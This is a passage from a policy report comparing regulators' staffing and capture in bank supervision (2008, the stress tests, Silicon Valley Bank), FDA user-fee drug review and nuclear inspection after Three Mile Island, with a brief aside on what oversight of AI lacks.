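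Understaffing explains even less in the case of Washington Mutual, a thrift with about $300 billion in assets that became the largest bank failure in American history. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the staff of a Senate subcommittee, found that OTS examiners repeatedly identified serious problems with the bank's lending and risk management from 2004 to 2008. The bank promised to fix them and did not. The OTS took no enforcement action until the losses ran into billions, and it obstructed examiners from the FDIC, the agency that insures deposits. Reich once called the bank "my largest constituent", and it supplied more than a tenth of his agency's fee income. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* describes the Senate staff's diagnosis as regulatory capture.

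The biggest commercial banks had government examiners working in their offices, but this did not prevent Citigroup's near-failure. In 2009 the New York Fed commissioned a review of its supervision, which found that many examiners had been reluctant to press banks to change (CU Times, 2014). It demoralized them when banks complained about intrusion and senior managers did not back the examiners. Some interviewees also blamed the deference on examiners' lack of seniority and training. A lack of expertise can look like timidity, because an examiner who tells a highly profitable bank to shrink has to defend that demand against the bank's own experts, and may sensibly avoid an argument they don't know enough to win.

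The Commission's evidence is less one-sided than its verdict. Legal power is only one part of capacity, and the Commission also found that senior officials did not clearly understand the financial system they oversaw. Officials who believe a bank is safe have not really chosen to let it fail. In 2007, the Fed's chairman and the Treasury secretary said that the trouble in subprime mortgages would be contained. A month before Lehman failed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out who was exposed to the firm's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts.

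Whether supervisors had found the problem helps separate the explanations. At AIG they had not, and at Northern Rock they had looked too rarely and too briefly to grasp how serious it was. Better-trained staff might have changed the outcome at both. At Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, supervisors had already identified many of the weaknesses, so extra examiners would probably have found more of them without changing the outcome.

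Four of the ten commissioners dissented from the report, and three of them argued that it blamed too much on American regulation, since large banks also failed in several European countries with different rules and supervisors. Those failures weaken any explanation that depends on one agency's staffing or courage. They are better explained by a belief, shared by supervisors in many countries, that large banks understood their own risks and had every reason to control them. That belief made it seem reasonable to let banks use their own models, to review a fast-growing lender every three years, and to assign 13 people to five investment banks.

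In the American cases, regulators seem to have lacked the will to act more than the capacity, partly because of how agencies were funded and how they came to supervise particular firms. An agency that could lose its largest fee-payer to a rival regulator had a constant reason to be lenient. Congress evidently agreed, since in 2010 it voted to abolish the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) but transferred most of its examiners to other bank regulators.

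## Bank supervision after 2008

By early 2009, investors trusted neither the big banks' accounts nor the supervisors who had accepted them. In late February the Federal Reserve and two other agencies began a stress test, which estimates how much a bank would lose in a specified downturn and whether enough capital would remain. The test covered all 19 US-owned bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with more than $100 billion in assets. They held two-thirds of the banking system's assets and now included Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which the SEC had previously supervised.

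Bernanke (2009), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, described a team of more than 150 examiners and analysts who worked for ten weeks. That is about eight people per bank, compared with the SEC's teams of three. The agencies could hardly have recruited and trained such a team in the time available, so they must have taken most of its members from other work, which means the stress test depended more on concentrating existing staff than on adding new staff.

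### How the 2009 test worked

The supervisors wrote two economic scenarios. One followed the consensus of professional forecasters, and the other assumed a deeper recession with a steeper fall in house prices. Each bank then estimated its losses and income for 2009 and 2010 under both. To guide the estimates, the supervisors gave every bank the same expected loss rates, such as 3% to 4% on prime mortgages and 21% to 28% on subprime ones in the worse scenario. A bank could use different rates if it had evidence that its loans were different.

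Examiners checked the submissions for missing information and optimistic assumptions, and questioned the banks' managers. They changed estimates they did not believe, partly by looking at what other banks had reported. Each bank also had to supply data on its mortgages in a standard format, including borrowers' credit scores and the size of each loan relative to the value of the house. Supervisors ran these data through their own statistical models to get a second estimate independent of the bank's.

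Finally, the supervisors calculated how much capital each bank lacked. Suppose a bank had $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $5 billion of common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. If the bad scenario cost it $8 billion, and income and reserves covered $5 billion of that, its common equity would fall to $2 billion, or 2% of its risk-weighted assets. The supervisors wanted at least 4% left at the end of 2010, so this bank would have to add $2 billion.

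*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, published by the Federal Reserve on 7 May 2009, estimated that 19 banks would lose about $600 billion in the worse scenario. Projected loan losses were 9.1% over two years, higher than in the worst years of the 1930s. Ten of the banks had needed another $185 billion in capital at the end of 2008. Asset sales, changes to their capital and better earnings had since covered about $110 billion, leaving $74.6 billion to raise. The usual capital ratios would not have revealed this shortfall, because it was almost entirely in common equity and all 19 banks already met the legal minimums.

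Supervisors normally keep examination results confidential, but this time they published each bank's estimated losses, partly to reduce investors' uncertainty. By November the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Dallas Fed (2009). The increase was not due to the test alone, because the Treasury had promised to supply any capital that banks could not raise privately. Critics called the scenario too mild. Unemployment in 2009 was higher than the scenario assumed, though house prices fell less.

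### What comparison adds

A supervisor who examines one bank at a time has little besides general experience to check the bank's own model against. A supervisor who has estimates from 19 banks for similar loans can see when one bank expects half the losses of its competitors, and that bank has to explain why its borrowers are safer. Bernanke singled out this kind of comparison as a lesson for ordinary supervision. Comparison also requires less expertise, since an examiner can spot an outlier without being able to build the model that produced it.

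Comparing banks' models cannot reveal an error that they all share. Before 2008, most banks' models underestimated how far house prices could fall, and 19 such models would have produced similar results. The common scenario addressed this by having supervisors, instead of the banks, decide how severe the downturn would be, but the test then covered only the risks that supervisors thought to include. The 2009 test left out the risk that lenders or depositors would withdraw their money, although such withdrawals had brought down Bear Stearns and Northern Rock.

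### The annual test and its critics

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made stress tests an annual requirement for large banks. From 2011 the Fed also reviewed their plans for dividends and share buybacks, and could block payments that would leave a bank too weak. Since 2020 the Fed has used stress test results directly to set capital requirements. If the test shows a bank's capital ratio falling by four percentage points, the bank must hold a "stress capital buffer" of roughly that much above the minimum.

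Repeating the stress tests created new problems. In 2015 Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated. Some correlation is expected, because a bank with risky loans one year usually has them the next. But a bank that can predict its result can adjust its holdings to improve the result without becoming safer.

The Fed long refused to publish its models in full because it feared that banks would load up on assets whose losses the models underestimated. It also feared that banks might copy its models instead of building their own, so that any mistake in them would spread through the industry. Banks objected that a secret formula was setting a binding legal requirement, and that their requirements jumped from year to year for reasons they could not check. Banking groups sued in December 2024.

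The banks largely won the argument. The Federal Reserve (2026) told Congress that in October 2025 it proposed to disclose the models and scenarios, and promised to seek public comment before making any significant change to the models. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* reports that the Fed finalized its changes on 30 September 2026. The Fed will publish the models and scenarios every year and base each bank's buffer on the average of that bank's two latest results.

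Publication helps outsiders find errors in the models, and banks could already guess much about them from years of results. But both changes slow the test down. If a bank's projected loss of capital rises from 3% to 5%, its buffer will reflect 4% in the first year and 5% only in the second. This delay matters much more for a fast-growing bank than for a stable one.

### How Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its supervisors

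Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as technology companies deposited the money they had raised from investors. It put much of it into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, when the state regulator closed it. Deposit insurance covered accounts only up to $250,000, and 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money before others did.

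Staff at the Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, reviewed the Fed's performance within seven weeks. The *Executive Summary* of that April 2023 review notes that the banking industry's assets grew by 37% from 2016 to 2022, while the Fed's supervision headcount fell by 3%. If workload grew in proportion to assets, staffing relative to workload fell to 71% of its 2016 level (0.97 ÷ 1.37), and each supervisor would have had to do about 41% more work to make up the difference.

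That overstates the decline, because the 37% includes inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 22% over the same years, and a loan that is larger only because prices have risen takes no longer to review. The starting point also matters, because the Fed had been adding supervisors steadily from 2009 to 2016. The decline was much steeper for SVB. Its scheduled supervision hours fell by over 40% from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while its assets grew from about $51 billion to about $115 billion.

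| | Change in assets | Change in staff or hours | Coverage compared with start |
|---|---|---|---|
| All banks, 2016–2022 | +37% | −3% | 71% |
| All banks, adjusted for inflation | about +12% | −3% | about 86% |
| SVB, 2017–2020 | about +125% | more than −40% | at most about 27% |

A 3% cut in staff cannot explain why supervisory hours at SVB, one of the fastest-growing banks in the country, fell by 40%. This suggests that the Fed's larger problem was where it assigned its staff. The last row doesn't show how many hours SVB should have had, because a bank that doubles in size doesn't need twice the hours.

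The Fed assigned supervisors by the size of the bank. Banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets came under a regional programme, whose examiners often had little experience of large firms. Larger banks had dedicated teams and closer monitoring. The threshold was $50 billion until July 2018, and raising it to $100 billion kept SVB in the lighter regional programme for at least three more years. It also kept the bank out of the reviews in which supervisors compare large banks' capital and liquidity (their ability to pay out cash on demand).

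SVB moved to the large-bank programme in February 2021. Its previous supervisory team had about eight people, and the San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more in March. Officials in Washington approved the positions in June, but the team still had 15 members in December 2022, according to the Federal Reserve review's chapter on supervision. Staff described a "cliff effect", in which the demands on the bank and its supervisors changed almost at once. They could not easily prepare for it because senior officials did not want them to apply large-bank standards early.

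### From finding to action

The new team found problems fairly soon, and in November 2021 it issued six findings about how SVB managed liquidity, including weaknesses in its emergency plan and in its analysis of which deposits customers might withdraw. That autumn, team members also considered downgrading the bank for poor governance. They and their superiors decided against it because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier and they thought they needed more evidence.

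Supervisors downgraded SVB in August 2022, the bank's first downgrade since at least 2017. This should have led to a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which a bank promises to fix its faults. Supervisors spent more than seven months drafting one, consulting lawyers, officials in Washington and the California regulator. They had not finished it when SVB failed, two days after the announcement that set off the run.

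Supervisors were slower still to act on interest rate risk. SVB had broken its own limits on this risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it got back within them by changing its model's assumptions about how long depositors would stay, and around the same time it removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. Examiners noted weaknesses in this area in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but made no formal finding until November 2022. When SVB began failing its own liquidity tests in July 2022, it switched to less demanding assumptions, and supervisors accepted its description of the shortfall as "operational".

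A stress test would probably not have caught this either. SVB was not due to take the Fed's test until 2024, and the harshest scenario in the 2022 test assumed a recession with very low interest rates, in which SVB's bonds would have gained value.

### Policy, culture or numbers

The Fed's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, put most of the blame on the bank's managers. It also blamed the looser rules that followed a 2018 law and a change in attitude under Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles. Fed staff said in interviews that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no written policy required this. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the cash and easily sold assets it had to hold in December 2022, and would have had to act. The reviewers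 admitted that one failure cannot show how much each cause contributed.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objected that the review blamed the 2018 reform instead of inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases. Rising rates caused the losses, but they affected every bank, and few others combined large holdings of long-term bonds with so many uninsured depositors from one industry.

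Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair in 2025, commissioned a new review of the 2023 bank failures from Starling, a consulting firm. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that the first review had been internal, hurried and limited in scope. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports the interim findings that Bowman presented in September 2026. The review found that supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, but that a "long-standing culture of risk aversion" made doing nothing feel safer than making a mistake. Bowman said that the looser rules had not caused the delays. A second interim review, which EconoTimes describes, found that staff did take substantial action, but that this was ineffective because authority was split between Washington and the regional Reserve Banks.

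There are reasons to treat these findings cautiously. The Fed has not released the full report, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first instalment as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators complained that Starling appeared closely connected to Quarles and that Bowman had voted for the 2019 rules in question. Barr, for his part, was reviewing decisions made mostly under a predecessor from the other party.

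The two accounts agree more than their sponsors do. Both describe supervisors who saw serious problems but kept collecting evidence, and both mention unclear lines of authority. They differ mainly on when the caution began. Starling calls it "long-standing", and the New York Fed's 2009 study of its own examiners gives this some support, since it described much the same reluctance years before Quarles arrived. But Bowman's defence of the looser rules concentrates on 2022, and the rules had their clearest effect earlier, when the higher threshold kept a rapidly growing bank under a small team with limited experience of large firms.

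More supervisory staff would therefore have helped most between 2018 and 2021, when a larger team could have found Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses while the bank was small enough to fix them easily. By 2022 the team had found many of them but lacked the authority, or the nerve, to act quickly.

### Fewer supervisors with a narrower focus

On 30 October 2025, Bowman told staff that the Fed's Division of Supervision and Regulation would shrink from nearly 500 authorized positions to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). The cuts were to come mainly through departures and voluntary payouts. She had reduced the division by about 30% by September 2026, according to Once.

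These positions are in Washington, whereas most examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks, so the cut does not mean the Fed has 30% fewer supervisors. The division sets policy, oversees the Reserve Banks and helps decide on enforcement against large banks. If its total workload stayed the same, each remaining employee would have to do about 43% more work (1 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.43). Publishing the stress test models each year and answering comments on them add to that workload.

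Barr, who had stayed on the Fed's board, argued that the cuts would make supervisors slower to respond to risks, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025). He pointed out that building up the staff had taken nearly a decade. Relying on voluntary departures makes this worse, because the people with the best offers elsewhere are often those an agency most needs to keep.

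Bowman argues that supervisors had spent their time on the wrong things. SVB had dozens of open findings when it failed, and she says in *Modernizing financial regulation* that "more findings do not equal better supervision". She has told examiners to concentrate on weaknesses that could seriously damage a bank's finances or cause it to fail. According to JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026), the Fed is also reviewing its open findings and plans to turn less important ones into nonbinding observations.

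The list of SVB's 31 open findings in the 2023 review partly supports her argument. By a rough count, 13 concerned computer systems and data security, six concerned liquidity, and one concerned interest rate risk. A team with fewer computer and data security findings to follow up might have pressed the bank harder about its bonds and deposits.

However, the Fed was already trying to concentrate on important risks. Its regional programme used a model to shift examiners' hours from low-risk banks to high-risk ones, yet the hours spent on SVB fell. According to the Federal Reserve, supervisors did not consider interest rates a material risk at SVB until late 2022, and so did not examine them thoroughly. Some of the most useful findings could have looked like paperwork. The finding on "deposit segmentation" asked SVB to analyse its depositors in more detail, and a run by those depositors later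 brought the bank down. Supervisors can only focus on the most important risks if they identify them before something goes wrong, and they often do so through broad examinations.

The argument for a smaller Washington staff is stronger on delay. If too many people had to agree before anyone could discipline SVB, removing some of them could speed up decisions, provided the rest have clear authority. Bowman has addressed this by requiring examination teams to report monthly to the head of supervision any matter on which they were unsure whether to act. In October 2026 she also announced that supervision would move to five regions, each under a single leader (Berry 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*).

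The same plan would raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. Fixed dollar thresholds catch more banks as prices rise, and the Fed is preparing a proposal to update many of them every five years for inflation and economic growth. But with a higher threshold, a fast-growing bank is larger by the time experienced supervisors arrive. SVB added roughly $100 billion in assets in 2021, while the Fed was still assembling the team to supervise it.

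## The FDA and drug review paid for by user fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve every new medicine before a company can sell it. In the late 1980s the median approval took 29 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2017). Since 1992 drug companies have paid for extra reviewers in return for review deadlines, and the FDA now takes less than half as long. The FDA rebuilt its capacity because patients and companies complained that it was delaying too many medicines, unlike bank supervisors, who rebuilt theirs after being too lax.

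### The bargain of 1992

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends the FDA the results and raw data from its animal tests and clinical trials, along with details of how it will make the drug. FDA staff then check whether the evidence shows that the drug is safe and effective. By 1992 they were so far behind that Congress told the agency to clear a backlog of overdue applications equal to more than six months' normal volume, as BioCentury's *FDA claims success in speeding up approvals* (1994) reports. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, blames the delays for over 70% of new medicines going on sale abroad first.

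Third Way, a centre-left think tank, blames slow drug reviews partly on unpredictable annual funding. It credits AIDS activists, who staged "die-ins" and occupied the FDA's headquarters, with forcing a change. The idea of charging companies was older. Woodcock and Junod's *PDUFA Lays the Foundation* traces it to the 1950s.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), companies paid a fee with each application and annual fees for their factories and products. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2002) explains how Congress kept the fees from replacing tax funding. The FDA may collect fees only if its annual appropriation is at least as large as in a base year, adjusted for inflation. It must also spend at least as much tax money on drug review as it did in a base year.

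In exchange, the FDA accepted deadlines. It aimed to review 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of "priority" applications, those for drugs that promise a significant advance, within 6 months. In 1997 it agreed to cut the standard deadline to 10 months. Congress must renew the act every five years, or the fees stop.

### More reviewers and shorter waits

The number of staff reviewing drugs rose from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,346 in 2000, according to GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002). An FDA white paper, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, puts it at 2,503 in 2004. Meanwhile, the number of new products to review was fairly flat, at 121 applications in 1998 and 101 in 2001. The FDA's coverage ratio therefore probably rose a good deal, which no overseer in the earlier cases achieved while its industry was growing.

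The first two rows below come from the GAO. The last row takes its fee total from PolicyRisk's *FDA's Annual Prescription Drug Fees Rise to Fund Reviews and Staffing* and its approval times from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026).

| | Fee money | Median approval, standard drugs | Median approval, priority drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
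| 1993 | $9 million spent | 27 months | 21 months |
| 2001 | $161 million spent | 14 months | 6 months |
| 2026 | about $1.43 billion to collect | 12 months | 8 months |

User fees paid for 7% of drug review in 1993 and about half in 2001. By the early 2020s, industry fees of all kinds, including those on generic drugs, covered about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human medicines.

Since 2012, the FDA has started the review clock for most novel drugs only after a 60-day check that the application is complete. A 10-month deadline therefore falls 12 months after the company applies, and a 6-month deadline falls after 8. This change helps explain why reviews of priority drugs seem to have become slower since 2001. The median approval now comes almost exactly at the deadline.

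Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) reports that a study in *Health Affairs* found the fee programme had not affected approval times. That is hard to reconcile with the table unless approval times depended on the number of reviewers and not on the source of their pay. In that case, Congress could have achieved the same result with tax money, but it had not done so.

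Reviewers could also meet the deadlines without making a final decision. A reviewer short of time could send an "approvable" letter listing unresolved issues, which met the deadline and started another round of review. The GAO found that the share of standard applications approved in the first round fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001. For standard drugs with new active ingredients, the median approval time rose from about 13 months to 20. The problem later eased, and the FDA reports first-round approval for 68% of the standard applications and 76% of the priority applications filed in fiscal year 2024.

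### What the rest of the agency lost

The law protected tax funding for drug review but not for the FDA's other work, which includes food, medical devices and blood products. The agency had about 9,000 staff in both 1992 and 2000. As drug review gained more than 1,000 people, the staff for everything else fell 15%, from 7,736 to 6,571.

The safeguard against replacing tax money with fees contributed to this. If the FDA spent too little tax money on drug review, it would lose the right to spend fees and have to lay off reviewers. Officials could not calculate the exact minimum until the year was over, so they usually spent 3% to 10% more than required. Congress also did not fund about $250 million in mandatory pay rises between 1994 and 2001, and the agency took the money from the unprotected programmes. It inspected fewer makers of medical devices, and the Congressional Research Service found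 that generic drugs took longer to review than before 1992.

FDA officials told the GAO that heavy workloads led review staff to skip training. Reviewers need training to keep up with new science, but it is easy to postpone when every application has a due date. Turnover in most of the scientific jobs involved in reviews was also higher than in comparable jobs at other federal health agencies.

### Deadlines and drug safety

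In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have severe safety problems later. They counted a problem as severe if the FDA later required a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, or if the drug left the market for safety reasons. By their first count, 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline had such problems, compared with 3% of the others.

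The FDA found mistakes in Carpenter's data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the 226 others. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said many were also missing from the FDA's own records.

The conclusion still held after the correction, but the percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If three of the 13 belonged in the other group, the gap would narrow to about 12% versus 6%, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

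Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first examining the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the fee law, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. The approval rate then dropped nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. There was no such peak before 1992.

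They then followed 337 drugs approved from 1993 onwards, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and his colleagues suspect that deadlines cut short the final discussions, in which the FDA and the company settle the label and the plan for managing risks.

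Reviewers might also approve the easy drugs early and leave the difficult ones until the end. Drugs approved near a deadline would then have more problems even if nobody had rushed. To test this, the team compared those drugs with ones the FDA had approved after similar lengths of review before it had deadlines, and got similar results.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reply that the 2012 study contains clear data errors and omits obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between approval just before a deadline and later safety problems. Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had disputed the first study, was defending his employer's record. Both sides analysed a few hundred drugs with a small number of serious failures, so modest changes in method can reverse the result. The rush of approvals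 before deadlines is well established, but it remains uncertain whether the rush caused harm.

The overall rate of safety withdrawals is also inconclusive. The GAO found that it rose from 1.56% of drugs approved in 1993–1996 to 5.34% of those approved in 1997–2000. But the rate for the eight years after the user-fee law was 3.47%, only slightly higher than the 3.10% for the eight years before it.

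### What faster approval was worth

Delay also harms patients, though the harm is harder to see. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fee law had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from faster review at about 56,000 years of life, assuming it caused all the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons.

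The published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), put the gain to patients and companies at $14 billion to $31 billion. Philipson and Sun put the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

Philipson's team measured harm using side effects that doctors, patients and companies had reported to the FDA, but most side effects go unreported. Correcting the count for one drug could be enough to reverse the result. The team attributed 1,349 deaths to the painkiller Vioxx, which was on sale from 1999 to 2004. But a study led by David Graham, an FDA safety officer, compared the medical records of patients on Vioxx and on similar drugs, and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease. If 44% of these were fatal, and each death meant the loss of 16.2 years of life, as Philipson's team assumed,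 the total loss was between 627,000 and 998,000 years, at least twice the estimated gain from all the faster approvals. Another FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate as the product of a mathematical model.

It is also unclear how much of this harm to blame on the fee law. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a six-month review. Ten months later its maker, Merck, had results from a large trial that showed more heart attacks among patients taking it. At the pace of the 1980s, the FDA would probably still have been reviewing the drug and could have taken the trial into account. But about two years passed between the FDA getting those results and a warning appearing on the label, partly because the agency had to negotiate the wording with Merck. In that case the FDA failed to act promptly on evidence about a drug already on the market, and for the law's first ten years it could not spend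 fees on that kind of work.

### Do the fees amount to capture?

Americans filled 1.9 billion prescriptions in 1992 and 3.1 billion in 2001, so the FDA had far more drug use to monitor for side effects. The 2002 renewal of the user-fee program let the FDA spend fees on monitoring drugs for up to three years after approval and aimed to double the monitoring staff to almost 100. The FDA planned to spend about $71 million on this over five years, or about $14 million a year, compared with the $332 million spent on drug review in 2002. Starting in fiscal year 2008, the FDA could use fees to monitor a drug for as long as it was on sale.

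Critics can point out that the FDA negotiates the goals with the industry, and that Congress had no part in writing the early ones. The goals have no force of law. The latest agreement took 127 negotiating sessions, according to Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*. Patient and consumer groups had separate meetings, and minutes published by the FDA (2026) show that their seventh meeting was a half-hour online call to confirm that the talks with industry were over.

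The industry also bargains well. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that the FDA wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that ran their first human trials overseas, but by April 2026 the talks had turned this into a $2 million discount for trials in the United States. *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate of Drug Withdrawals* (Lurie, 2002) cites a survey by the consumer group Public Citizen in which FDA doctors said they had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved over three years.

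But a company pays the application fee whether the FDA approves its drug or refuses it. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* explains that the agency sets its rates based on the money it needs and the number of applications it expects. Approving more drugs therefore does not raise its income, and more products on the market mean a lower annual fee for each. A drug company also cannot switch to a more lenient American regulator, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it chose the Office of Thrift Supervision. The *Health Affairs* study found no sign that the FDA favoured larger and more powerful companies.

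On this evidence, the fees do more to speed up reviews and direct the FDA's attention than to secure approvals. That still gives the industry a good deal of influence, because an agency that measures itself by review deadlines will assign its staff to the work that has them. Giving patients a seat in the main negotiations, or setting a goal for how quickly the FDA acts on new safety evidence, would address that influence more directly than returning to tax funding, which left the agency with its backlog.

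### Why capacity kept up, and what AI lacks

The FDA's user fees grow with its review workload, although the agency needed several attempts to achieve this. Between 1998 and 2002, it collected about $57 million less than it had expected because companies filed fewer applications. Reviewers still got busier, partly because the 1997 renewal of the fee program had committed them to meeting companies during drug development. They handled 1,471 meeting requests in 2001, none of which brought in a fee. Since fiscal year 2008, the FDA has adjusted the fees for workload as well as inflation.

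Companies have been willing to pay because they cannot sell a drug until the FDA approves it. The fee for a full application in fiscal year 2026 was $4.68 million. A drug with sales of $1 billion a year brings in about $2.7 million a day, so getting approval two days sooner brings in more revenue than the fee. This gives the industry an unusual reason to lobby for a better-staffed regulator.

The five-year expiry date also helps. The American Action Forum describes five years as long enough to plan hiring and short enough to reset the goals as science and workloads change. Congress also has to look at this budget every five years, whereas it can neglect an ordinary agency's budget for a decade.

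AI lacks most of these conditions. Frontier developers in the United States generally do not need the government's approval to release a model, so a slow review does not delay their releases and they have little reason to pay for a faster one. A charge on developers could still raise money, but support for it would have to come from legislators rather than from the companies paying it.

AI reviews are also harder to count. An approved drug remains the same molecule, but a developer can change a model after release, and it is not obvious which changes deserve a new review. The FDA could double its staff while the number of applications stayed fairly flat, whereas the number of large AI models is forecast to grow by nearly 60% a year under a fixed threshold. AI reviewers also have no settled equivalent of the clinical trial for deciding what evidence is enough. An expiry date would be the easiest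 part of the FDA system to copy, since a legislature can put one in any law.

### Staff cuts and the 2027 deadline

The 1992 law protects the FDA's funding better than its staffing. In the spring of 2025, the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's roughly 20,000 jobs. It promised to spare reviewers and inspectors, but many of the project managers, policy specialists and other support staff whom reviewers depend on lost their jobs. Soon after the announcement, the FDA gave reviewers an AI tool to help them read documents.

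In June 2025 the FDA told KalVista, a small drug company, that the agency would miss its deadline for deciding on a treatment for a rare swelling disorder because of a heavy workload and limited resources. It approved the drug a few weeks later. One late decision does not show a wider slowdown, and first-round approval rates did not collapse for applications filed in fiscal year 2024, many of which the FDA decided during the cuts. But those rates do not measure whether decisions were late, and the effects of lost experience could take years to appear.

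The fee law's safeguards deter Congress from cutting the FDA's appropriation, but they do not stop an administration from dismissing staff. Deep enough staff cuts could even endanger the fees, because the agency can collect them only if it keeps spending the required amount of tax money on drug review.

The current version of the law expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA published its proposed agreement with industry for the following five years on 14 August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, calls it the first in thirty years to get "shorter, cheaper, and lighter on hiring". That is risky so soon after the cuts, unless the number of applications falls or each reviewer can do more.

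The proposal would let the FDA extend a deadline once at its own discretion. The agency would also commit to sending companies its comments on a drug's label one to two months before the decision is due. Both changes could relieve the last-minute rush that Carpenter and his colleagues described. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomes new pre-application meetings about factories, because manufacturing problems often delay drugs with strong trial results.

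The FDA must send the final agreement to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. A law that must pass by a fixed date attracts unrelated demands, and BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants 'America First' on the table* (2025) predicted that the White House or Congress would be tempted to use this one as a bargaining chip. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, a senior FDA official said the result was unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. The previous renewal became law in 2022, on the day the old fees were due to expire.

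## Nuclear inspection after Three Mile Island

A nuclear reactor, unlike a drug, keeps changing after it is approved, because parts wear out and staff come and go. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore has to inspect reactors for decades after it licenses them. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed how little attention the NRC had paid to inspection. Afterwards, the NRC put inspectors at every plant, and the companies that ran the plants began to inspect one another.

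### What the Kemeny Commission found

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from one of its two reactors. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped. President Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission blamed people more than equipment, according to Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*.

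The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it had neglected overall safety. Congress had created the agency in 1974 partly to separate regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, but one of its commissioners still thought it was geared to nurturing a growing industry. If a safety problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and go on licensing plants without solving it. As Devanney notes in *TMI Lessons*, the Kemeny Commission underlined the sentence calling for fundamental changes, above all in the attitudes of the NRC and the industry.

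GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations, found that the NRC had known for some time about many of the weaknesses in training, design and procedures, but had not considered most of them important. The companies had also failed to learn from one another. Eighteen months before the accident, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, urged the firm to warn its customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

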